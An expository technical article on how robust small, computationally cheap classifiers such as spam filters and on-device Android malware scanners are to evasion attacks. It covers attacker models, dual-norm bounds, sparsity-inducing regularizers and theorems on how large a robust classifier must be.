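# Robustness to evasion when the classifier must stay computationally simple

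## What evasion is, and what keeping a classifier simple means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as wanted mail and spam, or harmless apps and malicious ones. Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, relies on classifiers, and some of its checks have to run on the phone in the moments before the owner installs an app. One such check is a set of rules that search an app for text or binary patterns typical of known malware families (Google, 2025). Malware writers rewrite their programs to get past checks like these. Google (2023) gave polymorphic malware, whose identifiable features can change, as a reason for adding a further scan. Researchers call it an evasion attack when someone changes an input so that an already trained classifier gives it the wrong label.

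*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evasion back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam message could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began putting the text inside images. Filter developers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images.

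Some of those countermeasures made filtering require more computation. Looking up words takes almost none, whereas reading the text in a suspect image takes a good deal. A large mail provider can perhaps supply it, but there is often too little available for a filter on a phone or a monitor that must read every message in a busy service. The designer then has to ask how much security is lost by using a small classifier.

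### The attacker

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In evasion, the attacker wants a malicious input to pass as legitimate while the system otherwise works normally. Making the system useless to everyone and extracting private data from it are different goals, and they pose different problems. Some attackers need a particular file to reach a particular victim, while others only need any one of their files to get through anywhere.

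An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows all of these, and testers use this as the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, trains a substitute classifier on similar data and attacks that, hoping the same attack will work on the real classifier. Perfect knowledge is more plausible for a classifier on a phone than for one on a server, since anyone who owns the phone can in principle copy the model off it. Frequent updates shorten the time such a copy is useful. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced detection rules that the company can push to phones as threats change.

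Capability is what the attacker may alter, and by how much. An evader touches only inputs at test time. (Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning.) Write $x_0$ for the list of feature values of the original malicious input and $g(x)$ for the classifier's score, where a higher score means more suspicious. The attacker then solves

$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon .$$

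Here $d$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget, the most that the attacker may change.

The choice of $d$ separates sparse attacks from dense ones. A sparse attack changes few features, possibly by a lot. The standard example is a spammer who swaps a few telltale words. Each word is a feature with value 1 or 0, and the budget is the number of words changed. For numerical features, the corresponding measure is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A dense attack changes many features slightly, such as shifting every pixel of an image by too little to notice. Its budget is in the $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line distance) or the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest change to any feature).

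Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, ran attacks in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. On the usual grey scale from 0 to 255, their $\ell_1$ budget of 2,000 is enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white, which leaves specks on the image. Their $\ell_2$ budget of 250 is enough to change all 784 pixels by about nine levels each, which looks more like a slight blur. That blur has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 7,000, far over the $\ell_1$ budget. So a claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the norm and the size of the budget.

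A norm is also a rather crude description of what a malware author can do. Demontis, Russu and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily insert new objects into a PDF file but can't simply delete the malicious ones, so their simulated attacker could only raise feature counts. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the app file $z$ from its feature vector $\Phi(z)$. Its attacker searches $\Omega(z)$, the set of permitted rewrites, for the one whose features score lowest. A feature vector that no working app can produce is not a threat, and *Adversarial Patterns* (2022) also requires that attacks on Android classifiers correspond to working apps.

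The rewritten app must also remain malware. In *When the Guard failed the Droid*, Berger, Hajaj and Dvir (2020) reduced the detection rate of some Android detectors to zero, then checked whether their altered apps still ran and still did harm. They note that this check was uncommon. An experiment that omits it may overestimate the attacker and so make the classifier look weaker than it is.

### Clean and robust accuracy

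Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. A spam filter needs both, because one that flags every message catches all spam, however it is altered, but also flags all legitimate mail.

For malware and spam, researchers often replace accuracy with the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. For Android malware, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) sets the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate apps raise an alarm, then plots the share of malware that evades detection as the $\ell_1$ budget grows. The full curve is more informative than any single point because one classifier may detect more malware than another when the attacker can change two features, but less when the attacker can change twenty.

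Robust accuracy measured against the strongest attack tried can be too high but never too low, because a file counts as correctly classified whenever the attack fails to find an alteration that works. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 malicious files have some alteration within the budget that would get them through, but the tester's attack finds one for only 100 of them. The tester reports 90% robust accuracy, when the true figure is 70%. Biggio and Roli recommend perfect-knowledge attacks because they bound how far performance can fall, but the bound holds only if the attacker also finds the best alteration. This is easy for a linear score under a simple norm but usually hard for a neural network, and shrinking the network can make the search harder without making the network safer. For example, a network that rounds its internal values to a few bits has a gradient of zero almost everywhere,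 so an attack that follows the gradient may stall even when a successful alteration exists. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget changes the label of a given input, and the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly labelled is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the weights $w$ that make the average loss on the training examples small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Adversarial training solves

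$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L\big(f_w(x'),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of example $x_i$ and $A(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions that the attacker could produce. In practice the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs an attack against the current model to find a bad $x'$ for each, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered examples, and repeats with the new model. The inner maximum is the attacker's move and the outer minimum is the defender's. If the attack in the loop is weak, the model learns to resist a weak attack, and a test with the same attack won't reveal it.

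### Which cost the designer has to limit

"Simple" has several meanings here. One is that the classifier needs few resources to make each decision once it is in use, and people measure those resources in at least six ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Features extracted | Facts the device must compute from the raw input | How hard each fact is to obtain |
| Nonzero weights | Weights that can affect the result | Hardware that multiplies by the zeros anyway |
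| Parameters | All the numbers that training sets | How often one decision uses each number |
| Bits | Storage for the model, or precision of its arithmetic | The work of preparing the input |
| Operations per input | Additions and multiplications for one decision | Time spent moving data in and out of memory |
| Latency | Time from input to label on a named device | Energy, and the result on any other device |

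A classifier can be very simple by one of these measures and far from simple by another. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When the features are 0 or 1, it only has to add the weights of the features that are present, which is about as little computation as a classifier can need. The linear Android detector in *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) works this way and fits in about 280 kB, yet it took ten seconds on average to analyse an app on a phone. The measurement doesn't separate the steps, but a phone can add up a list of weights in far less than a second, so nearly all of that time must have gone on unpacking the app and disassembling its code. Halving the number of weights would save almost no time unless it let the phone skip part of the disassembly.

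The 280 kB file works out to about half a byte for each of Drebin's roughly 545,000 features. A 32-bit weight takes four bytes, so either most of the weights were zero or the file was compressed.

Conversely, many classifiers with few trained weights still need a lot of memory and computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar training examples, may have no trained weights, but it has to store those examples and compare each new input with them. Arp and colleagues note that a rival Android detector of this kind was too slow for a phone. Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, distinguishes two meanings of sparsity, using few features and using few training samples. A support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes) may use few training samples and still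 need every feature.

The choice of features also determines which attacks the classifier could detect. Drebin inspects an app's code without running it, so no choice of weights would help it detect malicious code that the app downloads or decrypts later. Demontis, Melis and colleagues call the lack of run-time analysis Drebin's most obvious limitation and leave attacks of that kind out of their tests. The amount of computation a phone can handle changes over the years, though, and Google's 2026 announcement describes Live Threat Detection, which analyses the behaviour of apps on the device as they run.

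A designer can also move some of the work elsewhere. According to Google's announcement of Play Protect's code-level scan, a phone can extract signals from an app that Play Protect has never scanned and send them to Google's servers for closer analysis. This resembles a cascade, in which a simple classifier receives every input and passes the doubtful ones to a more complex classifier. The limit on complexity then applies only to the first classifier, but an input that it wrongly clears never reaches the second.

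The computation needed to train a classifier is separate from the computation needed to run it. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on a dedicated machine and sent only the finished weights to the phone, so the phone's limits didn't restrict training. But Demontis notes that secure learning methods tend to need much more time and memory to train than ordinary ones, and names this as one of the main reasons few people adopt them. The burden is heaviest where the defender has to retrain often to keep up with new malware.

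### The problem stated formally

With these pieces the problem fits on one line. Choose the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f:\ \mathrm{cost}(f)\,\le\, B}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)\Big].$$

$B$ is the upper limit for one decision, in whichever of the six measures is the binding constraint. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs the filter will receive in use, and training approximates it with the available examples. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker knows $f$ and picks a change for each input separately. When only one class of input is altered to evade the filter, as with spam, $A(x)$ contains only $x$ for a legitimate input.

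Limiting a classifier's computation can do harm in three ways, which a toy spam filter can illustrate. Suppose every spam message contains two particular words that no legitimate message contains, the spammer can change one word per message, and the filter may check up to $B$ words.

- *No robust classifier of cost $B$ exists.* With $B = 1$ the filter checks one of the words. Its clean accuracy is 100%, and the spammer deletes that word and gets everything through. With $B = 2$ the filter flags any message that contains either word, and the same spammer gets nothing through.
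- *A robust classifier exists, but training doesn't find it.* Let $B = 2$, and let the training procedure add words one at a time until accuracy on unaltered mail stops rising. It stops after the first word, since accuracy is already perfect, and never arrives at the two-word filter.
- *A robust classifier exists only at lower clean accuracy.* Go back to $B = 1$, and suppose that 80% of spam also contains a link that the spammer can't remove without losing the sale, and that no legitimate message contains it. A filter that checks only for the link catches 80% of spam with or without an attack. To get that robustness the designer gives up a fifth of the spam that the one-word filter would catch on a day without attacks.

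The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If no robust classifier exists within the computational limit $B$, better training can't produce one. The designer has to either allow more computation per decision or defend against a smaller attack budget.

Evidence about evasion and simple classifiers comes from proofs, controlled experiments and reports from deployed systems. A proof can cover every classifier that uses a given amount of computation and every attack within the attack budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only for data that satisfy its assumptions, and real malware may not. A controlled experiment holds the data and the attack fixed and varies one property of the classifier. For example, Demontis, Russu and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier with five different penalties on its weights and attacked all five in the same way, so differences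 in the results point to the penalty. The experiment covers only those data and that attack. A report from a deployed system involves real adversaries and real running costs, but usually offers nothing to compare them with. Google counted more than 27 million new malicious apps that Play Protect's real-time scanning identified outside its store in 2025. Without the number it missed, or a simpler scanner's results on the same apps, nobody can work out from that count how much a phone's limits reduce security.

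## How the attack decides the best weights of a linear classifier

With a few lines of algebra, a designer can find both the worst attack on a linear classifier within a given budget and the weights that best resist it. Depending on the attack, those weights need many features or only a few, so limiting computation at deployment reduces security against only some attacks.

### The largest possible drop in the score

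A linear classifier with $d$ features gives an input $x$ the score

$$g(x) = w\cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

and flags the input if the score is 0 or more. The bias $b$ is a constant that sets how much evidence the classifier needs. If the attacker changes $x_0$ to $x_0-\delta$, the score falls by $w\cdot\delta$, and the attacker wants the largest fall that the budget $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ allows. The dual norm of the weights is the largest fall for a budget of 1:

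$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u .$$

A budget of $\varepsilon$ allows $\varepsilon$ times as much, so the score falls by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, works out how the attack determines the best weights for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms. With an $\ell_1$ budget, one unit of change to feature $j$ lowers the score by at most $|w_j|$. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, $\|w\|_\infty$, and the score falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker moves straight toward the boundary by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every feature move by $\varepsilon$ at once, so the attacker changes them all and the score falls by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|)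 = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. In general, an $\ell_p$ budget lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $\ell_q$ is the dual norm of $\ell_p$ and $1/p+1/q=1$.

These are upper limits, because an attacker who has to stop when a feature reaches 0 can't use the whole budget on one feature and moves on to the feature with the next largest weight.

The dual norm matters only relative to the score. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten multiplies every score, and every drop an attacker can cause, by ten, and leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged. The attacker needs a budget of $g(x_0)/\|w\|_*$ to bring a malicious input's score down to zero. A designer therefore wants weights that give malicious inputs high scores while keeping the dual norm small.

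An $\ell_\infty$ attack can do a lot of damage with tiny changes to an image because the small effects of each pixel add up over hundreds of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that a logistic regression model, which is linear, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%.

### Two filters for the same file

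Suppose a malicious file has all eight binary features, and a filter with a bias of $-5$ has to detect it. One filter uses only two features, with weights $(4,4,0,0,0,0,0,0)$. Another gives all eight features a weight of 1. Both give the file a score of $8-5=3$.

If the attacker removes one of the two features with a weight of 4, the two-feature filter's score falls to $-1$ and the file gets through. Against the eight-feature filter, three removals only bring the score down to 0, which still counts as malicious, so the attacker needs a fourth.

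Now suppose the features are numerical readings, each equal to 1 in the malicious input, and the attacker can lower every one of them by $\varepsilon$. Both sets of weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 8, so both scores fall by $8\varepsilon$ and both filters fail once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. The two-feature filter therefore gives the same protection with a quarter of the features.

An $\ell_2$ attack is also dense, but the eight-feature filter is still more robust to it than the two-feature filter. The $\ell_2$ norm of its weights is about 2.8, compared with 5.7 for the two-feature filter, so the attacker has to move the input about twice as far. Sparse weights can therefore make a classifier less robust to a dense attack.

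### Training against the worst case

The example compares weights that are already fixed. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves a theorem about how to find good weights for a support vector machine (SVM), which trains with the hinge loss $h(t)=\max(1-t,0)$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a malicious example and $-1$ for a legitimate one. The loss on an example is $h(y_i g(x_i))$, which is zero when $y_i g(x_i)$ is at least 1 and otherwise equals the amount by which it falls short of 1.

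Xu and colleagues let an adversary add noise $\delta_i$ to each of the $n$ training examples, with a single budget $c$ for all of the noise together. If the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear boundary classifies all of them correctly, then

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\ \Big[c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\Big].$$

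Training a linear classifier against the worst noise gives the same weights as ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

Noise of size $\|\delta_i\|$ changes an example's score by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the score moves in the wrong direction. Noise that totals $c$ therefore adds at most $c\|w\|_*$ to the loss. The adversary can always add exactly that much. Because the data aren't separable, any choice of weights leaves at least one example on the wrong side of the boundary, where each further unit of error adds a full unit of loss. The adversary reaches the limit by applying all the noise to that example. The worst-case loss therefore equals the original hinge loss plus $c\|w\|_*$ for every choice of weights, so both have the same minimum.

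With an $\ell_2$ budget, the right-hand side is the standard SVM, apart from a rescaling of $c$. Training an SVM in the usual way therefore also trains it against $\ell_2$ noise.

Both conditions of the theorem matter. On separable data, every example may have a score well beyond 1, and some of the noise then does no damage because it only uses up that slack. The penalty is then an upper bound on the damage rather than its exact size. Demontis, Russu and colleagues describe non-separability as easily verified in practice, but a data set with far more features than examples will often be separable.

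The shared budget is a bigger departure from evasion. One spammer's changes to a message don't use up anyone else's budget, so each malicious input should have a budget of its own. Training against that attacker means minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1-y_i g(x_i)+\varepsilon_i\|w\|_*,\;0\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is zero for a legitimate example, since nobody alters it. The dual norm still appears, but it is now inside the loss and stops mattering for any example with a high enough score. Take the eight-feature filter and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. The attack lowers the malicious file's score from 3 to 1.4, the hinge loss stays at zero, and this example gives no reason to shrink the weights. A separate $\ell_1$ penalty would go on shrinking them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this point about logistic regression and concludes that an $\ell_1$ penalty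 is more pessimistic than adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they were largely concerned with noise. They considered it far too conservative to give each of the $n$ examples its own budget of $c$, which allows a total of $nc$. That objection is weaker when an attacker alters every malicious input. For evasion, the theorem is therefore a better guide to which norm the designer should penalize than to how heavily to penalize it.

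Later work supports this use. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) finds that adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks also has a regularizing effect in regression, and relates it to the LASSO (regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty). *Robust Cost Sensitive Support Vector Machine* (2015) extends the equivalence to noise sets whose size varies between examples. Russu takes this as a reason to penalize errors on malicious and legitimate examples differently in training. In his tests the change helped only slightly, because he also had to keep false alarms at 1%.

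The equivalence also means that robust training takes little computation, because a designer who knows the right norm only has to change the penalty. Russu points out that an SVM with an $\ell_\infty$ penalty is a linear program, which is simpler to solve than the standard SVM's quadratic program.

### When the best weights are also the cheap ones

According to the theorem, the best penalty against a sparse attack is on $\|w\|_\infty$, which depends only on the largest weight in absolute value. Once one weight has reached a given size, raising the others to that size doesn't increase the penalty, so training enlarges the weight of any feature that helps even a little. Under strong regularization, the weights tend to end up equal in absolute value. Researchers had already recommended even weights on heuristic grounds, and Demontis, Russu and colleagues use the theorem to explain when this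 advice is right. But a filter with even weights has to extract every feature and store a weight for each one, which may require more computing power or memory than a phone has available.

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the right penalty is $\|w\|_1$, which has the opposite effect. Each unit of weight adds the same amount to the penalty, whichever feature it is on. A feature that reduces the loss by less than this amount per unit of weight gets a weight of exactly zero, so the penalty that improves security also reduces the number of features the device has to extract.

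Malware scanners often use binary features, so an attacker can't change every feature slightly. Demontis, Russu and colleagues consider only sparse attacks, which change few features, realistic for their spam and PDF filters. Attacks that make small changes everywhere suit images, sound and sensor readings.

Even there, an $\ell_1$ penalty isn't always the best choice. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error that a trained linear classifier makes on new inputs under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The bound assumes that some linear rule correctly labels every input and every perturbed version of it within the attack budget. It has a term for ordinary learning and a term that grows with $\varepsilon$, and both depend on how many features matter and how many are present in each input.

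Suppose that there are 10,000 features, that the true rule uses 100 of them, and that all the nonzero weights and feature values equal 1. If every input has all 10,000 features, the attack term is 100$\varepsilon$ under an $\ell_1$ penalty and 1,000$\varepsilon$ under an $\ell_2$ penalty, leaving out a factor common to both. The ordinary term is also smaller under $\ell_1$. If instead the true rule uses all 10,000 features but each input contains only 100 of them, the attack terms are equal, and the ordinary term is more than forty times larger under $\ell_1$. Tsilivis and colleagues expect $\ell_2$ to do better here, even under attack. These are upper bounds, so they suggest but don't guarantee which penalty will do better. They still give reason to doubt that a classifier can use sparse weights without losing accuracy when evidence is spread thinly over many features.

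Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the errors instead of bounding them. Their results apply to Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. They checked the results in simulations with 1,000 features. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_1$ penalty beat the $\ell_2$ penalty when training examples were scarce and the attack budget was large.

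They also tried penalties in between, of the form $\sum_j |w_j|^q$. The best exponent $q$ moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grew, so neither standard penalty was best for moderate attacks. An exponent above 1 makes weights small but generally not zero. On such data, a designer who insists on sparse weights to reduce computation therefore gives up some robust accuracy unless the attack is strong.

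### Measuring and trading sparsity

A designer who faces sparse attacks and can't afford every feature needs something between the two extremes. Demontis, Russu and colleagues use two measures to describe where a classifier lies. The sparsity $S$ is the fraction of weights that are exactly zero. The weight evenness is

$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty},$$

the average size of a weight divided by the largest. It equals 1 when all the weights have the same size and $1/d$ when only one of them is nonzero.

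Their compromise is the octagonal regularizer, a mixture of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ penalties:

$$\|w\|_{8} = (1-r)\|w\|_1 + r\|w\|_\infty, \qquad 0<r<1 .$$

The name comes from the case of two weights, where the points with $\|w\|_8\le 1$ form an octagon. A larger $r$ tends to make the weights more even, and a smaller $r$ tends to make more of them zero. Training is still a linear program.

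The table gives these quantities for the two filters from the example and for a third that puts a weight of 2 on four of the features.

| Weights | Removals needed to evade | $S$ | $E$ | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Octagonal norm | Octagonal norm at $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 4, six of 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8 | $8-4r$ | 6 |
| Four of 2, four of 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | $8-6r$ | 5 |
| Eight of 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | $8-7r$ | 4.5 |

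The $\ell_1$ penalty is the same for these filters, and any positive $r$ gives the eight-feature filter the smallest octagonal norm because all eight features are equally useful here. Suppose instead that the last four are less reliable, and that a filter using all eight needs a total weight of 9 to do as well as the others do with 8. With even weights, its octagonal norm is $9-7.875r$. The four-feature filter then has the smaller penalty when $r$ is below about 0.53, and the eight-feature filter does above that. By choosing $r$, the designer decides how useful a feature has to be for the device to extract it.

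Demontis, Russu and colleagues chose $r$ and the overall strength of the penalty by maximizing $\mathrm{AUC}+\alpha E+\beta S$ in cross-validation on the training data. The AUC is the probability that a random malicious example scores higher than a random legitimate one. For PDF malware and handwritten digits, they set $\alpha=\beta=0.1$. The last two terms then add up to 0.1 for every filter in the table, because $E+S=1$ whenever all the nonzero weights have the same size. These terms therefore favour equal weights among the features in use, regardless of how many there are. For spam they doubled $\alpha$, so the sums become 0.125, 0.15 and 0.2, which favours using more features. In their tests, the octagonal regularizer produced more zero weights but was somewhat less secure against sparse attacks.

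For designers who expect $\ell_2$ attacks but still need sparse weights, Demontis, Russu and colleagues suggest the elastic net, which combines the $\ell_1$ penalty with the squared $\ell_2$ penalty.

### Making the input sparse

A designer can also keep the weights unchanged and simplify the input. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, filter the input to a linear classifier to protect it from $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Without the filter, the attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which grows with the number of pixels $N$ if the weights stay about the same size.

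The defence relies on natural images being compressible. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of small, localized wave patterns, and most of the coefficients in that sum are close to zero. The front end computes the coefficients, keeps the $K$ largest, sets the rest to zero and passes the result to the classifier. This barely changes the image, because its content is in the large coefficients, but it removes most of the attacker's noise, which is spread over all the coefficients.

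Marzi and colleagues prove that the damage falls to a fraction of about $K/N$ if the attacker knows the weights but not the front end. An attacker who knows both can target the coefficients that survive, and the fraction is then at most of the order of $K/N$ times a power of $\log N$. The proofs assume the attack is too weak to change which $K$ coefficients are largest, which means the smallest coefficient kept must exceed $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any wave pattern. This condition is easier to meet when the patterns are confined to a few pixels. The proofs also treat the classifier's weights as independent random numbers centred on zero, which trained weights are not.

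The experiment supports the theory on a small problem. A linear SVM distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 98.2% accuracy, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.25, on pixels scaled from $-1$ to 1, reduced this to zero. Marzi and colleagues then retrained the SVM on images filtered to keep 2% of their coefficients. An attacker who didn't know about this front end now reduced accuracy by about 1%, and an attacker who knew about it reduced accuracy by about 4%. When they kept many more coefficients, the better-informed attack did less damage than the less-informed one because it targeted the wrong coefficients. They acknowledge that repeated attack steps would do better there but didn't test them. Their figures for 2% are more trustworthy, since the condition on coefficient size held approximately in that case, but robust accuracy under the strongest possible attack could still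 be lower.

The front end saves only some of the multiplications in the final score. The device still has to transform each image, and it has to store a weight for every coefficient because the front end keeps different coefficients for different images. The front end probably also does little against sparse attacks, because an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot creates large coefficients, which the front end keeps.

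### Features that attackers can't change freely

So far we have assumed that every feature is equally easy to change in either direction. In real files, some features are harder to change than others. An attacker may be able to rename a function in seconds but need days to make the malware work without a function it depends on.

The dual-norm argument can also handle unequal costs. If changing feature $j$ by one unit costs $a_j$, and the attacker's total cost can't exceed $\varepsilon$, the score falls by at most $\varepsilon\max_j |w_j|/a_j$. A feature that costs more to change can therefore safely have a larger weight. In the eight-feature example, suppose that removing either of the first two features costs 5 and removing any of the others costs 1. The attacker can remove four of the other six features to evade the filter with eight equal weights, at a cost of 4. Evading the two-feature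 filter now costs 5, so it is both simpler and harder to evade.

Similar adjustments exist for dense attacks. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) shows that, with enough data, giving features different weights in an $\ell_\infty$ attack is equivalent to giving them different weights in the $\ell_1$ penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues find that when a matrix defines the attacker's distance, so that distance depends on direction, the penalty should use the inverse of that matrix. In each case the designer has to study malware to learn how hard each change is for the attacker.

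Some attackers can change features in only one direction. In the PDF tests by Demontis, Russu and colleagues, for instance, the attacker could only add features. Adding a feature lowers the score only if its weight is negative, so this attacker cannot exploit positive weights, however uneven they are. Neither filter in the example has a negative weight, so adding features would not get the malicious file past either one, even though $E$ is 0.25 for one and 1 for the other.

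The same mismatch appeared in their PDF tests, where the octagonal SVM withstood the attack better than the standard SVM although its $E$ was lower. They recommend separate security measures for different kinds of manipulation, but maintain that $E$ was good enough for tuning. If an attacker can only add features, a designer could limit the size of the negative weights alone and let the positive ones be as sparse as the device requires.

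## How much larger a robust classifier must be

A designer can use the dual norm to find the linear classifier that best resists a given attack. On some data, though, even that classifier is easy to evade, while a larger one would withstand the same attack. Several theorems give estimates of how much larger it must be, ranging from no larger at all to more parameters than any computer could store, mostly because their assumptions about the data differ.

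### A task that defeats every linear classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks on which some simple classifier is accurate, even when random noise is added to the inputs, but no simple classifier is robust to adversarial perturbations. A more complex classifier is both accurate and robust on these tasks. The simple classifiers can be linear ones, for example.

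Each input has 1,000 features, each equal to 1 or $-1$. Half the inputs are malicious ($y=1$) and half are legitimate ($y=-1$), and each feature independently equals $y$ with probability 0.6. The attacker can alter inputs of either class, changing every feature by up to 0.9 (the $\ell_\infty$ budget).

One linear classifier adds up 1,000 features and flags the input if the total is positive. For a malicious input the total averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 31, so the classifier makes fewer than one error in a billion. If every feature moves by a random amount between $-0.9$ and 0.9, the movements mostly cancel, and it still makes fewer than one error in ten million. But an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.9 lowers the total by 900, and the classifier then misses practically every malicious input.

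Choosing other weights doesn't solve the problem. Scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, and let $C$ be the share on features that point to the correct label. Without a bias, the score favours the correct label by $C-(1-C)=2C-1$. The attack reduces this by 0.9, so the classifier withstands it only when $C$ exceeds 0.95. Since $C$ is at most 0.6 on average and never negative, it can exceed 0.95 for at most $0.6/0.95$, or 63%, of inputs. Adding a bias raises this limit to no more than 64%.

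If the classifier rounds each feature to 1 or $-1$ before adding, it undoes the attack, because a change of 0.9 can't push a feature past zero. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy.

Rounding takes one comparison per feature, which almost any device can do. The designer in this example therefore loses security by insisting on a linear classifier, and a small departure from linearity restores it. Nakkiran gives other examples in which the robust classifier must be exponentially more complex. He also suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seen in practice may come from the classifiers researchers use and not from the data. The linear classifiers in the rounding example show this trade-off, since one that reads a single feature is right 60% of the time with or without the attack, while the one that adds all the features is almost always right without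 the attack and almost always wrong with it.

### When the gap is exponential

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove an exponential gap in size for neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a linear score from the previous layer's outputs, and in a ReLU network it replaces a negative score with zero.

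The data look easy to classify, since a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly and any two inputs from different classes are at least $2s$ apart. In the $\ell_\infty$ version, the first $d-1$ features give a position on a grid, with about $K=1/(2s)$ possible values for each feature. The last feature is slightly above ½ for malicious inputs and slightly below ½ for legitimate ones, so a classifier can tell them apart by checking that feature alone. The labels follow no pattern across the grid.

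An attacker can set the last feature to exactly ½ with a tiny change, which leaves the position on the grid as the only evidence, so a robust classifier must memorize the labels of nearly all $K^{d-1}$ positions. The number of labels a network can memorize depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the network must be exponentially large in $d$. Li and colleagues put the minimum on the order of $(2s)^{-(d-1)/6}$ parameters, and any smaller network has a robust error above a fixed positive constant. The same argument gives an exponential bound for every other type of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

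With $s=0.1$ and 3,072 features, the size of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the formula gives about $10^{357}$ parameters. But the proof requires inputs spread fairly evenly over all $5^{3071}$ grid positions, with worst-case labels. No collection of images or apps could fill such a grid, and in real data neighbouring inputs often share a label.

Li and colleagues therefore also consider data on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface inside the feature space. They cite work that compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to nearly 10 numbers each. For well-behaved surfaces, a network whose size is exponential in $k$ (up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent) is enough, and for some data it is also necessary. The minimum size is then on the order of $(2s\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$. For $k=10$ and $d=784$, ignoring constants, that is about 5,700 parameters when $s=0.01$. When $s=0.1$ it is less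 than one, so the bound no longer restricts anything. The proof that such a network is enough also assumes that altered inputs stay on the surface, which an attacker has no reason to ensure.

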